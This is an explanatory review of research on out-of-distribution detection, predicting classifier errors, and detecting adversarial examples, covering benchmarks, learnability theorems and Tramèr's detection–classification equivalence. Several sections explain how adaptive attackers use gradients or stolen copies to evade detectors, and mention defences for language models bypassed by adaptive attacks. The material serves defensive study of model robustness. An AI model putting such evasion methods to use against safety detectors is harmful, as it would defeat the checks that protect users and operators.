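Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no amount of refinement can make such scores reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs. Softmax and energy scores reflect how strongly the logits favour the known classes, while distance scores show whether the network's features are unusual. An input can look normal on both counts and still come from a different distribution.

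In their simplest example, Li and colleagues gave pictures of dogs to a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified those three classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, because training had never rewarded it for separating the two. Using Mahalanobis distance to distinguish dogs from the training classes gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

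Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for four ImageNet classifiers to find out how much a better score could achieve. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using labeled features from both. No real detector has this information in advance. Even so, the oracle could not cleanly separate new examples from the harder image collections. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. But the test shows that much of the difficulty comes from the features rather than the choice of score.

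Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse than the oracle, largely because it also counts features that are irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in feature space. But the best directions depended on the unfamiliar data, so someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose them. For one vision transformer, directions chosen to detect objects from outside the ImageNet classes made the score much worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

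Scores based on logits can be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label may be reasonable. These familiar photographs get low confidence, and the AUROC for separating them from objects outside the ImageNet classes was only about 0.6. Striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, but the networks gave them as much confidence as ordinary photographs. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

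Whether a detector has failed can depend on which task is being tested, as one of Li and colleagues' text experiments shows. The language model BART had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of detection. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so BART may have answered many of those examples correctly. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers would want the correctly answered examples to be accepted.

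### Ensembles, outlier exposure and scale

Li and colleagues also examined the standard remedies. Ensembles flag inputs on which several networks disagree, since networks should disagree most where they have little training data. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement is about which known label is right, rather than whether any of them is. With unlimited pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a method that estimates uncertainty about a network's parameters would find none left, but a picture of a cat would still be unfamiliar. To test this, they used such a method to train the last layer of a network on those three classes. As the training set grew, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network. Because the experiment kept the features fixed, it is weaker evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks, which may learn different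 features.

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to the training data and teaches the network to be uncertain about them. It minimises

E[loss(f(x), y)] + α·E[loss(f(x′), uniform)]

where x is a familiar image with label y, x′ is an outlier, "uniform" means equal probability for every class, and α sets the weight of the second term. For a CIFAR-10 network, this improved the detection of most types of new-class image, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images that still belonged to known classes. Training a network to be unsure about a broad range of images can evidently make it worse at recognising unusual members of the classes it knows.

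Adding an "anything else" class has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Larger models trained on more data do better because they learn more varied features, but progress on the difficult cases is slow. The largest model tested was a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, and even with that model the oracle's error was above 5% on objects outside the ImageNet classes. The best of six practical scores did worse than the oracle throughout.

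Another idea is to train a generative model to estimate p(x), the probability density of familiar inputs, and flag inputs with low density. Li and colleagues show that a better estimate of p(x) can make a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Flagging inputs far from 0 in either direction, as the exact density of the familiar data implies, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only large values gives 0.92. The second rule corresponds to a badly wrong model that puts the mean of the familiar data far below 0, but it happens to work better on these unfamiliar inputs. The ideal detector would use the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), but the training data contain no information about the numerator.

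Defenders of OOD detection can still argue that a detector doesn't have to recognise every conceivable unfamiliar input to be useful. An oracle error slightly above 5% corresponds to an AUROC just below 0.95, which would be good enough for many purposes. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) suggests that practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties that the worst cases lack. This argument is convincing when operators know roughly what will go wrong, such as photographs being uploaded to a system that expects X-rays, but less so in open-ended settings like driving, where each unfamiliar input may be unfamiliar in a new way.

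### What the learnability theorems rule out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable. They call it learnable for a given collection of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, can come as close as we like to the best available detector for every pair as the training data grow.

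Provably, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs optimally for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. The two distributions may overlap, so the same input could come from either. The best decision then depends on the unfamiliar distribution, which the algorithm never sees.

Forbidding overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't generally solve the problem. Imagine that inputs are points on a line and that the training examples include 0.1 and 0.2 but nothing in between. The points in that gap could all be familiar or all be unfamiliar. The training examples are the same in both cases, so any algorithm treats a new input of 0.15 the same way in both and is wrong in one of them. More examples make the gaps smaller but never close them all.

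Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this non-overlapping case if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but it is so large that the result is not very reassuring. The number of possible CIFAR-10 images, 256 to the power of 3,072, has about 7,400 digits.

Garov and Chaudhuri show which additional assumptions help, and they distinguish two standards of success. The stricter standard, uniform learnability, requires that a fixed number of examples be enough for a given accuracy, whatever the true distributions are. The weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, requires only that the algorithm eventually stop with an accurate detector, and the number of examples it will need can't be known in advance.

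| Assumption | Learnable with no limit on examples fixed in advance? | Learnable with a fixed limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than some known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
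| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a bounded size |

When a gap of τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, any input within τ of a training example must be familiar, so the detector accepts those inputs and rejects all others. The number of examples this requires grows rapidly with dimension. With τ = 0.1, five well-placed examples cover the interval from 0 to 1. In ten dimensions, each example covers a ball with a volume of only about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 3.9 billion examples. Real photographs need fewer examples because they occupy a small part of the space of possible images, but nobody knows the value of τ for them.

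These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every kind of unfamiliar input. A particular detector may still work on particular data, and Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images whose subjects and styles clearly differ from those in the training set. The theorems don't address whether a detector can predict errors.

### Benchmarks for predicting errors

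Doubt about which label is right is a natural signal for predicting errors, and softmax confidence has been hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from several research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other's. They used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). When answers are ranked by confidence, the AURC is the average of the error rates among the top one, top two, top three and so on.

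Suppose a model gives five answers with confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and the third and fifth are wrong. The error rates for the top one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, the AURC, is about 0.20. It would be 0.13 if the two wrong answers had ranked last. A lower AURC can come from better ranking or from fewer errors, and both mean fewer silent failures.

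None of the methods beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of shifts. The table compares softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance for vision transformers that Jaeger and colleagues trained on each dataset. Every answer about an unknown class counts as wrong, so the AURC can be high in the last two rows.

| Test inputs | AURC, softmax | AURC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera images, no shift | 8.6% | 18.8% |
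| ImageNet categories, unseen subtypes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subtypes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 (new classes) | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| House numbers mixed with CIFAR-10 (new classes) | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Mahalanobis distance was slightly better when the test data contained new classes and clearly worse otherwise. Jaeger and colleagues also tested an idea behind many ensemble methods, that disagreement between networks should indicate new classes in particular. They used dropout to produce the different networks and found no such pattern.

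The ranking was the same on medical images. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested nine scores for detecting errors on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. To study errors on familiar data, they added no artificial shifts. No method consistently beat softmax confidence. An AUROC above 0.75 was achievable on every dataset, but at thresholds that flagged 20% of the correct answers, the methods still missed a very high share of errors on most datasets. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently improve detection of the remaining errors.

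Better calibration doesn't necessarily help detect errors either. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that gave identical answers and ranked them in the same order by confidence. The models' calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors.

Bungert and colleagues added realistic shifts to four biomedical tasks and found that no score reliably prevented silent failures. On skin images, the AURC of softmax confidence was 0.5% without a shift and 0.8% on images from clinics outside the training data. On types of lesion missing from the training data, it was 49%, about the same as guessing at random between "benign" and "malignant". The best score in the study lowered this only to 45.5%.

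The best choice of score also varied within a single kind of shift. One method beat all the others on skin images from a cancer centre in New York but did badly on images from a hospital in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, averaging over dropout runs made the results worse for darkened images and better for brightened ones. So a hospital can't assume that the score that worked best elsewhere will work best on its own images.

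Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared how well 20 methods, including the four scores described earlier, detect the errors of ImageNet classifiers. They used 77 test conditions: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, plus the filtered photographs of ImageNet-A and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. The table gives the average AUROC for three networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
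|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing at detecting errors. The features of misclassified inputs tended to be closer to a class centre than those of correctly classified inputs.

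### Checking whether an answer survives small changes

Another approach is to alter the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, slight blurring and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of changes that do not change the predicted label with the average change in confidence.

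On unshifted data, this score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors for every family of models. For pretrained convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

A short piece of algebra helps to explain this. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when someone alters the image. The label can change only if

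γ ≤ √2·‖Δ‖₂

With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the margin is 2, so a change to the logits must have a length of at least 1.41 to alter the answer. Lowering the first logit by 1 and raising the second by 1 makes them equal. Since the margin can be calculated from the original logits, a consistency check adds information only if the logits move more for wrong answers than for right answers with the same margin. On unshifted images, the size of the movement barely predicted errors among answers with similar margins (AUROC 0.515, where 0.5 is chance).

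A model can also be stable and wrong. On retinal scans, a ResNet-18 was right 63% of the time, but the mild changes didn't change its label 91% of the time. The rotation had no effect on these small images, which raises the 91% a little. Kalita and Singh can use the same inequality to certify, from the margin alone, that the six changes won't alter an answer. The certificate is useful against minor disturbances, but it doesn't mean the answer is correct.

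Consistency added information when something had distorted the confidence itself. It helped separate attacked images from clean ones, and it beat the margin on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, though that gain did not extend to other types of shift. Averaging the confidence over several altered copies of an image, instead of measuring whether the predictions agree, also worked better, raising the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 for networks trained directly on CIFAR-10.

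### What softmax confidence cannot see

Shin and Kim looked in a model's features for information that softmax confidence leaves out. ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 features, which softmax confidence reduces to one number. At any point in feature space, this number rises fastest in one direction and barely changes with small movements in the 767 directions perpendicular to it.

This fact alone doesn't show that softmax confidence misses anything useful, because any smooth score has the same property, even a perfect one that always equals the probability that the prediction is correct. Shin and Kim therefore tested which of the ignored directions contain information about errors.

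Most existing feature scores turned out to measure the same thing as softmax confidence, which is how clearly an input belongs to one class and not another. For example, when Shin and Kim used a feature score alone, comparing features with those of the predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the score with softmax confidence. The useful signal that softmax confidence missed was in directions where training features vary little. An image may look like a clear example of its predicted class in the directions where features vary most but be unusual for that class in the others.

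Their detector, CANARY, measures this in four steps, without retraining the network:

1. It finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. What is left is the residual r(x).
2. It measures the distance from r(x) to the 100th-closest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparing them with correctly classified validation images. A low percentile means that the input is unusual.
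4. It combines them as S = w·ln s_m + (1 − w)·ln s_r, with a weight w chosen on unshifted validation data.

Suppose an answer has a middling softmax confidence, so s_m = 0.5, but its residual is farther away than those of 99% of the validation images, so s_r = 0.01. With w = 0.8, the combined score is −1.48, the same as for an answer with a percentile of 0.23 on both measures. With w = 0.95, the equivalent percentile is 0.41, because the unusual residual lowers the score much less.

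Shin and Kim tested five networks under the 77 conditions, for a total of 385 combinations. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of them on excess AURC, the part of the AURC that perfect ranking would remove. It did so in 379 on AUROC, where the largest loss was 0.0002. The average gains were also small.

| Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, CANARY | Gain | Excess AURC, softmax | Excess AURC, CANARY |
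|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 | 5.82% | 5.78% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 | 8.23% | 8.13% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 | 6.14% | 5.69% |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 | 7.42% | 6.66% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 | 8.75% | 7.80% |

A gain of 0.0008 means that, out of 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, CANARY puts about eight more in the correct order. For EfficientNet-B4 the figure is 88, and on ImageNet-R, where that network gained most, it is 280. The count of 382 shows that the method rarely does harm, but it doesn't show that the method catches many more errors. The 385 combinations also aren't independent tests, because most use the same photographs with different corruptions.

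The weights help explain why the gains were safe but modest. For ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, the validation data led to a weight of 0.95 on softmax confidence, so the combined ranking could hardly differ from the original. The weight was 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose softmax confidence was the weakest on unshifted images. This pattern held across the networks Shin and Kim tested, so a developer can estimate from ordinary validation data whether CANARY is likely worth adding. It needs only about 50 microseconds per image and 0.6 gigabytes of stored features for ViT-B/16.

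CANARY leaves the hardest cases largely unsolved. On ImageNet-A, it raised the AUROC for ResNet-50 only from 0.554 to 0.556, although ResNet-50 is an extreme case because Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs using networks of that design. The ImageNet tests also contained only objects from known classes, so they don't show whether CANARY can flag an object the network has no label for. Shin and Kim note that their method can't catch an error if the input's features are typical of the wrong class in every direction. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks may have made errors of this kind when Li and colleagues showed it dogs.

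## Can a detector catch an attack designed to avoid it?

Nobody chose the images in these benchmarks to evade a detector. Unlike fog or a new scanner, an attacker can search for inputs that the detector misses, and needs only one. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the inputs near some image that produce wrong answers. An attacker who independently samples 500 such inputs has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one that the detector misses.

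Gradients can make the search much faster than random guessing. Without a detector, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier m wrong. If the system also rejects every input whose score g is below τ, the attacker needs a change that meets both conditions:

m(x + δ) ≠ y and g(x + δ) ≥ τ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

When the detector's score has a usable gradient, the attacker can add the score to the quantity being optimised and try to fool the model and the detector at once. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer took the defence into account.

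The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and may only be able to send it inputs and see the answers. A grey-box attacker falls in between. NIST treats adaptive attacks as white-box, the level that tests a system against the worst case. For that case, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that giving a classifier the option to reject inputs helps much less than it seems to.

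### Robust risk with and without a reject option

The theorem compares two error rates. Let x be a clean input with correct label y, let x̂ be an altered version, and let d measure the distance between them. For a classifier f that must always answer, the robust risk at distance ε is

R_adv(f, ε) = E[max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x̂) ≠ y}]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. An input therefore counts as an error if any altered version within ε gets a wrong label. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk.

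In Tramèr's terms, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input, written ⊥. Its robust risk with detection is

R_det(f, ε) = E[max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}}]

The detector must label the clean input correctly, but it may either label an altered version correctly or reject it. The risk is the fraction of inputs that the system rejects or gets wrong without any attack, or on which an attacker can cause a silent failure. A system that rejects everything has a risk of 1, the maximum, because it rejects every clean input.

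### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose that a detector has an error rate of α on clean inputs and a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr proved that anyone who has this detector can build a classifier without a reject option whose clean error rate is at most α and whose robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier gives the same label.
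2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and gives that input's label.
3. If no such input exists, it picks a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on a clean input x, and the attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. There are three cases.

- **The detector accepts x̂.** Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector's robustness guarantees that the label is correct.
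- **The detector rejects x̂, and the search finds an accepted input x′.** By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So x′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be correct.
- **The search finds nothing.** This can't happen, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.

The classifier therefore correctly labels every altered version within ε/2 whenever the detector is robust at ε. Its clean error rate can't be higher than the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives, and a clean input that the detector rejects already counts as one of the detector's errors.

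A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a cat is at position 0 and a dog is at position 10. The detector labels inputs within 1 of the cat as "cat" and inputs within 1 of the dog as "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust at ε = 8, because moving the cat by up to 8 never takes it into the dog's zone. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8, and the only label it finds is "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 6, the detector still rejects it, but the classifier searches from 2 to 10, and the only label it finds is "dog".

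Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. A receiver who gets 110 knows there was an error, and the code can detect up to two flipped bits this way. The original message was 111 if one bit flipped and 000 if two did, so the code can reliably correct only one error. A clean image corresponds to a valid message, and an adversarial example to a message with errors.

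### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector whose robust risk with detection at distance ε is at most β. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

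The proof starts with a clean input x, with correct label y, on which the classifier is robust at ε/2. The detector accepts x because no input within ε/2 has a different label. An attacker then moves x to some x̂ up to ε away. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it y. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ only if every input within that distance has the same label as x̂. So if the detector accepts x̂, the classifier must label x̂ as y too. This argument needs a midpoint, which exists for the usual norms on images but not for every measure of distance.

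Turning a detector into a classifier preserves clean accuracy, but the reverse lowers it to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the resulting detector rejects every clean input close to a decision boundary.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether a claimed result is plausible, starting with two fictitious defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Researchers would have doubted this immediately, because the best classifiers trained without extra data then reached about 79% at 4/255. Defence B has a reject option and a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. By the theorem, defence B would provide a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, although a very slow one. The claim for defence B still sounds more believable than the claim for defence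 A, because rejecting an attack seems easier than classifying it correctly.

Tramèr then examined 14 published detectors. Many papers reported only the rates of false alarms and missed attacks, so he calculated an upper bound on the robust risk with detection by adding both rates to the classifier's error rate on clean images. One CIFAR-10 detector flagged up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks, and its classifier had a clean error rate of 5%. These add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The table compares some of these implied figures with those of the best classifiers known at the time.

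| Data | Detector's budget ε | Detector's implied accuracy at ε | Best classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in Euclidean length | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 in Euclidean length | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel value | 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel value | 76% | 30% |
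| ImageNet | 2/255 per pixel value | 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The 8/255 and 2/255 rows show the two exceptions. One MNIST detector was claimed to work against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which contains nothing abnormal for a detector to find.

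These comparisons treat each paper's results as if they held against every attack. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector, so their measurements may be correct even where the implied worst-case accuracy is wrong. Tramèr also chose detectors whose papers reported usable numbers, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate for the whole field. Later re-evaluations broke many published detectors, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences of all kinds that adaptive attacks bypassed.

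Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, to 8/255 and 16/255, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

Newer detectors still rely on traces that attacks leave in a network. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a change to an image grows from one layer to the next. Across 12 combinations of datasets and models, at least one layer amplified the change beyond the range for harmless edits in about 88% of attacked images, compared with 4% of harmlessly edited ones. This is useful evidence about the attacks tested. But an attacker who knows about the trace can search for changes that grow more evenly, so security depends on how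 often the trace still appears under adaptive attack.

### Does it matter that the classifier is slow?

The constructed classifier has to search every input within ε/2, which is intractable for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a fast robust detector is impossible. In principle, robust detection could take little computation on a task where robust classification takes an enormous amount.

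Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier of this kind would be surprising, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. He cites a proof that, on one synthetic task, robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, regardless of how much computation is available. Networks trained against attacks on CIFAR-10 can also classify all their training images correctly under attack but do much worse on new images. The construction adds no training data and uses its extra computation only when classifying an input.

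*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) complicates the argument. It proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, if the guarantee must hold for every possible data distribution. Robustness may still need more data on particular tasks, but the theorem rules out a general need for more. Because the theorem limits the number of examples and not the computing time, slow methods could still get more robustness out of the same data.

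The search that turns a classifier into a detector is easier to approximate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two fast detectors that need no retraining. The formulas for the simpler one reduce to running a ten-step gradient attack on each incoming image and rejecting the image if the attack finds a change within the budget that alters the label. This is almost Tramèr's construction, but with a quick search instead of an exhaustive one and a search radius of ε instead of ε/2.

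An exhaustive search would catch every attack within the budget, because the original image lies within ε and has a different label. The quick search could miss some, but on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it missed none of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, including an adaptive one that pushed each image as far into the wrong class as the budget allowed. On a CIFAR-10 network built to limit how fast its outputs can change, it missed up to 1%. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of the adaptive attempts succeeded. An attacker could instead look for images on which following the gradient takes the defender's search in the wrong direction, and might succeed more often.

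The detector raises false alarms because it also rejects every clean image whose label the gradient attack can change. The table gives its results for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with the budget measured as Euclidean length.

| Budget ε | Attacks caught | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 93% |

At the largest budget, the system is safe mainly because it answers almost nothing. Training the network against attacks cut the second detector's false alarm rate at that budget from 94% to 32%. The detector improved because the classifier had become harder to attack, as one would expect from the equivalence.

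Zhang and colleagues also report that between 62% and 83% of the successful attacks on this network were formally certified as detectable. Checking the condition for certification requires the original clean image, which the operator of a deployed system doesn't have. The percentage therefore describes a test set, and the operator can't determine which incoming images the guarantee covers.

### Attacks without a small budget

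The theorem applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover adversarial patches, such as stickers, if researchers measure them by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, because two small patches in opposite corners of an image don't combine into one small patch. Attacks on language models are even harder to bound. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers almost always let the attacker write any text, so there is no distance limit ε for the theorem to halve.

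Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers who can submit any input but have limited computing power. As in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), the attacker must make most of the model's answers wrong, using inputs that the defender can't tell from natural ones. Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has a single attack procedure of size about S that fools every defender smaller than about √S, a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker smaller than about √S, or both. If S is a million, the weaker side has fewer than about a thousand units of computation.

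In one example, encryption prevents detection. Each natural input consists of a public encryption key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of that bit, and the correct label is the bit. A model can learn the task perfectly by copying the visible bit. The attacker encrypts a random bit and writes an unrelated random bit next to it. The correct label is now the encrypted bit, so the model is wrong half the time. If the encryption is secure, no efficient defender without the private key can tell the mismatched inputs from natural ones. The task is artificial, but it proves that learning a task well doesn't guarantee the ability to detect attacks on it.

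Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply here, partly because a defence in this setting doesn't have to identify each bad input, only flag an attacker's batch of inputs at a noticeably different rate from a natural batch. Gluch and colleagues also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, a defence that keeps computing after it sees the input can beat every fixed model of limited size on tasks with many valid answers.

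### When rejection has a cost

Robust risk with detection does not penalize the rejection of an altered input. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be misleading. One MNIST detector rejected only 1.8% of clean digits and had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection when each pixel could change by up to 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, it rejected some version in which no pixel changed by more than 0.02. An attacker who can't cause a wrong answer may still be able to stop the system from answering. The paper therefore penalizes rejections, most heavily for the smallest changes.

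Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) observe in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that a self-driving car that discards an altered stop sign won't stop, while one that brakes whenever it detects an attack may stop in a dangerous place. Instead of rejecting the image, they try to recover its original label by attacking it again until its label changes. This works best on attacks that barely cross the boundary between classes, since a small step back usually returns the image to its original class. It works less well on images far beyond the boundary and on attacks that aim for a class the network had considered unlikely.

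A defender can gain some robustness by waiting for the test inputs before settling on a model. The system in *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this using the unlabelled test images, including any altered ones, and it can also reject inputs. It reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 66.6% for the best classifier with neither advantage. The factor of two in Tramèr's theorem suggests a less favourable comparison, with the roughly 79% that classifiers reached at 4/255. That comparison is only rough, because the theorem assumes a detector that doesn't adapt to the inputs it receives.

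### Attackers who do not know the detector

Robust risk depends on whether a harmful input exists, regardless of whether anyone can find it. A detector with a very poor worst-case score may therefore still stop attackers who know little about it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a detector that depends on a secret string of bits. An attacker who knew the design but not the secret optimised against a guess at the bits, which partly reduced the mismatches that the detector relies on. Detection accuracy was between 84% and 90% on three image datasets, lower than against attacks that ignored the detector.

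The protection lasts only while the attacker can't build a good enough copy of the system. In a simulation by Biggio and colleagues, an attacker built such a copy of a malware filter from just 100 labelled files. An attacker can learn more from a system that returns its confidence score or its reason for rejecting an input than from one that returns only a label.

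## How far do robust training and guarantees reduce these failures?

By Tramèr's theorem, a detector that reliably caught attacks could be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks half as large. Defenders therefore still have to make the classifier itself hard to fool, mainly by training it on attacked inputs. Tests with known attacks show how well this has worked, while certificates prove a narrower claim.

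### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss J(θ, x, y) on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst permitted alteration of each example:

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the defender trains the model to minimize the resulting loss (the outer minimum). In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with this min-max formulation and with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

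One training step on a batch of labelled images works as follows:

1. Set the change δ for each image to zero or to small random values.
2. Take a fast-gradient-sign step of size α, which moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip each value's total change to between −ε and ε, and keep the pixel within its valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original, correct labels, and adjust θ to lower it.

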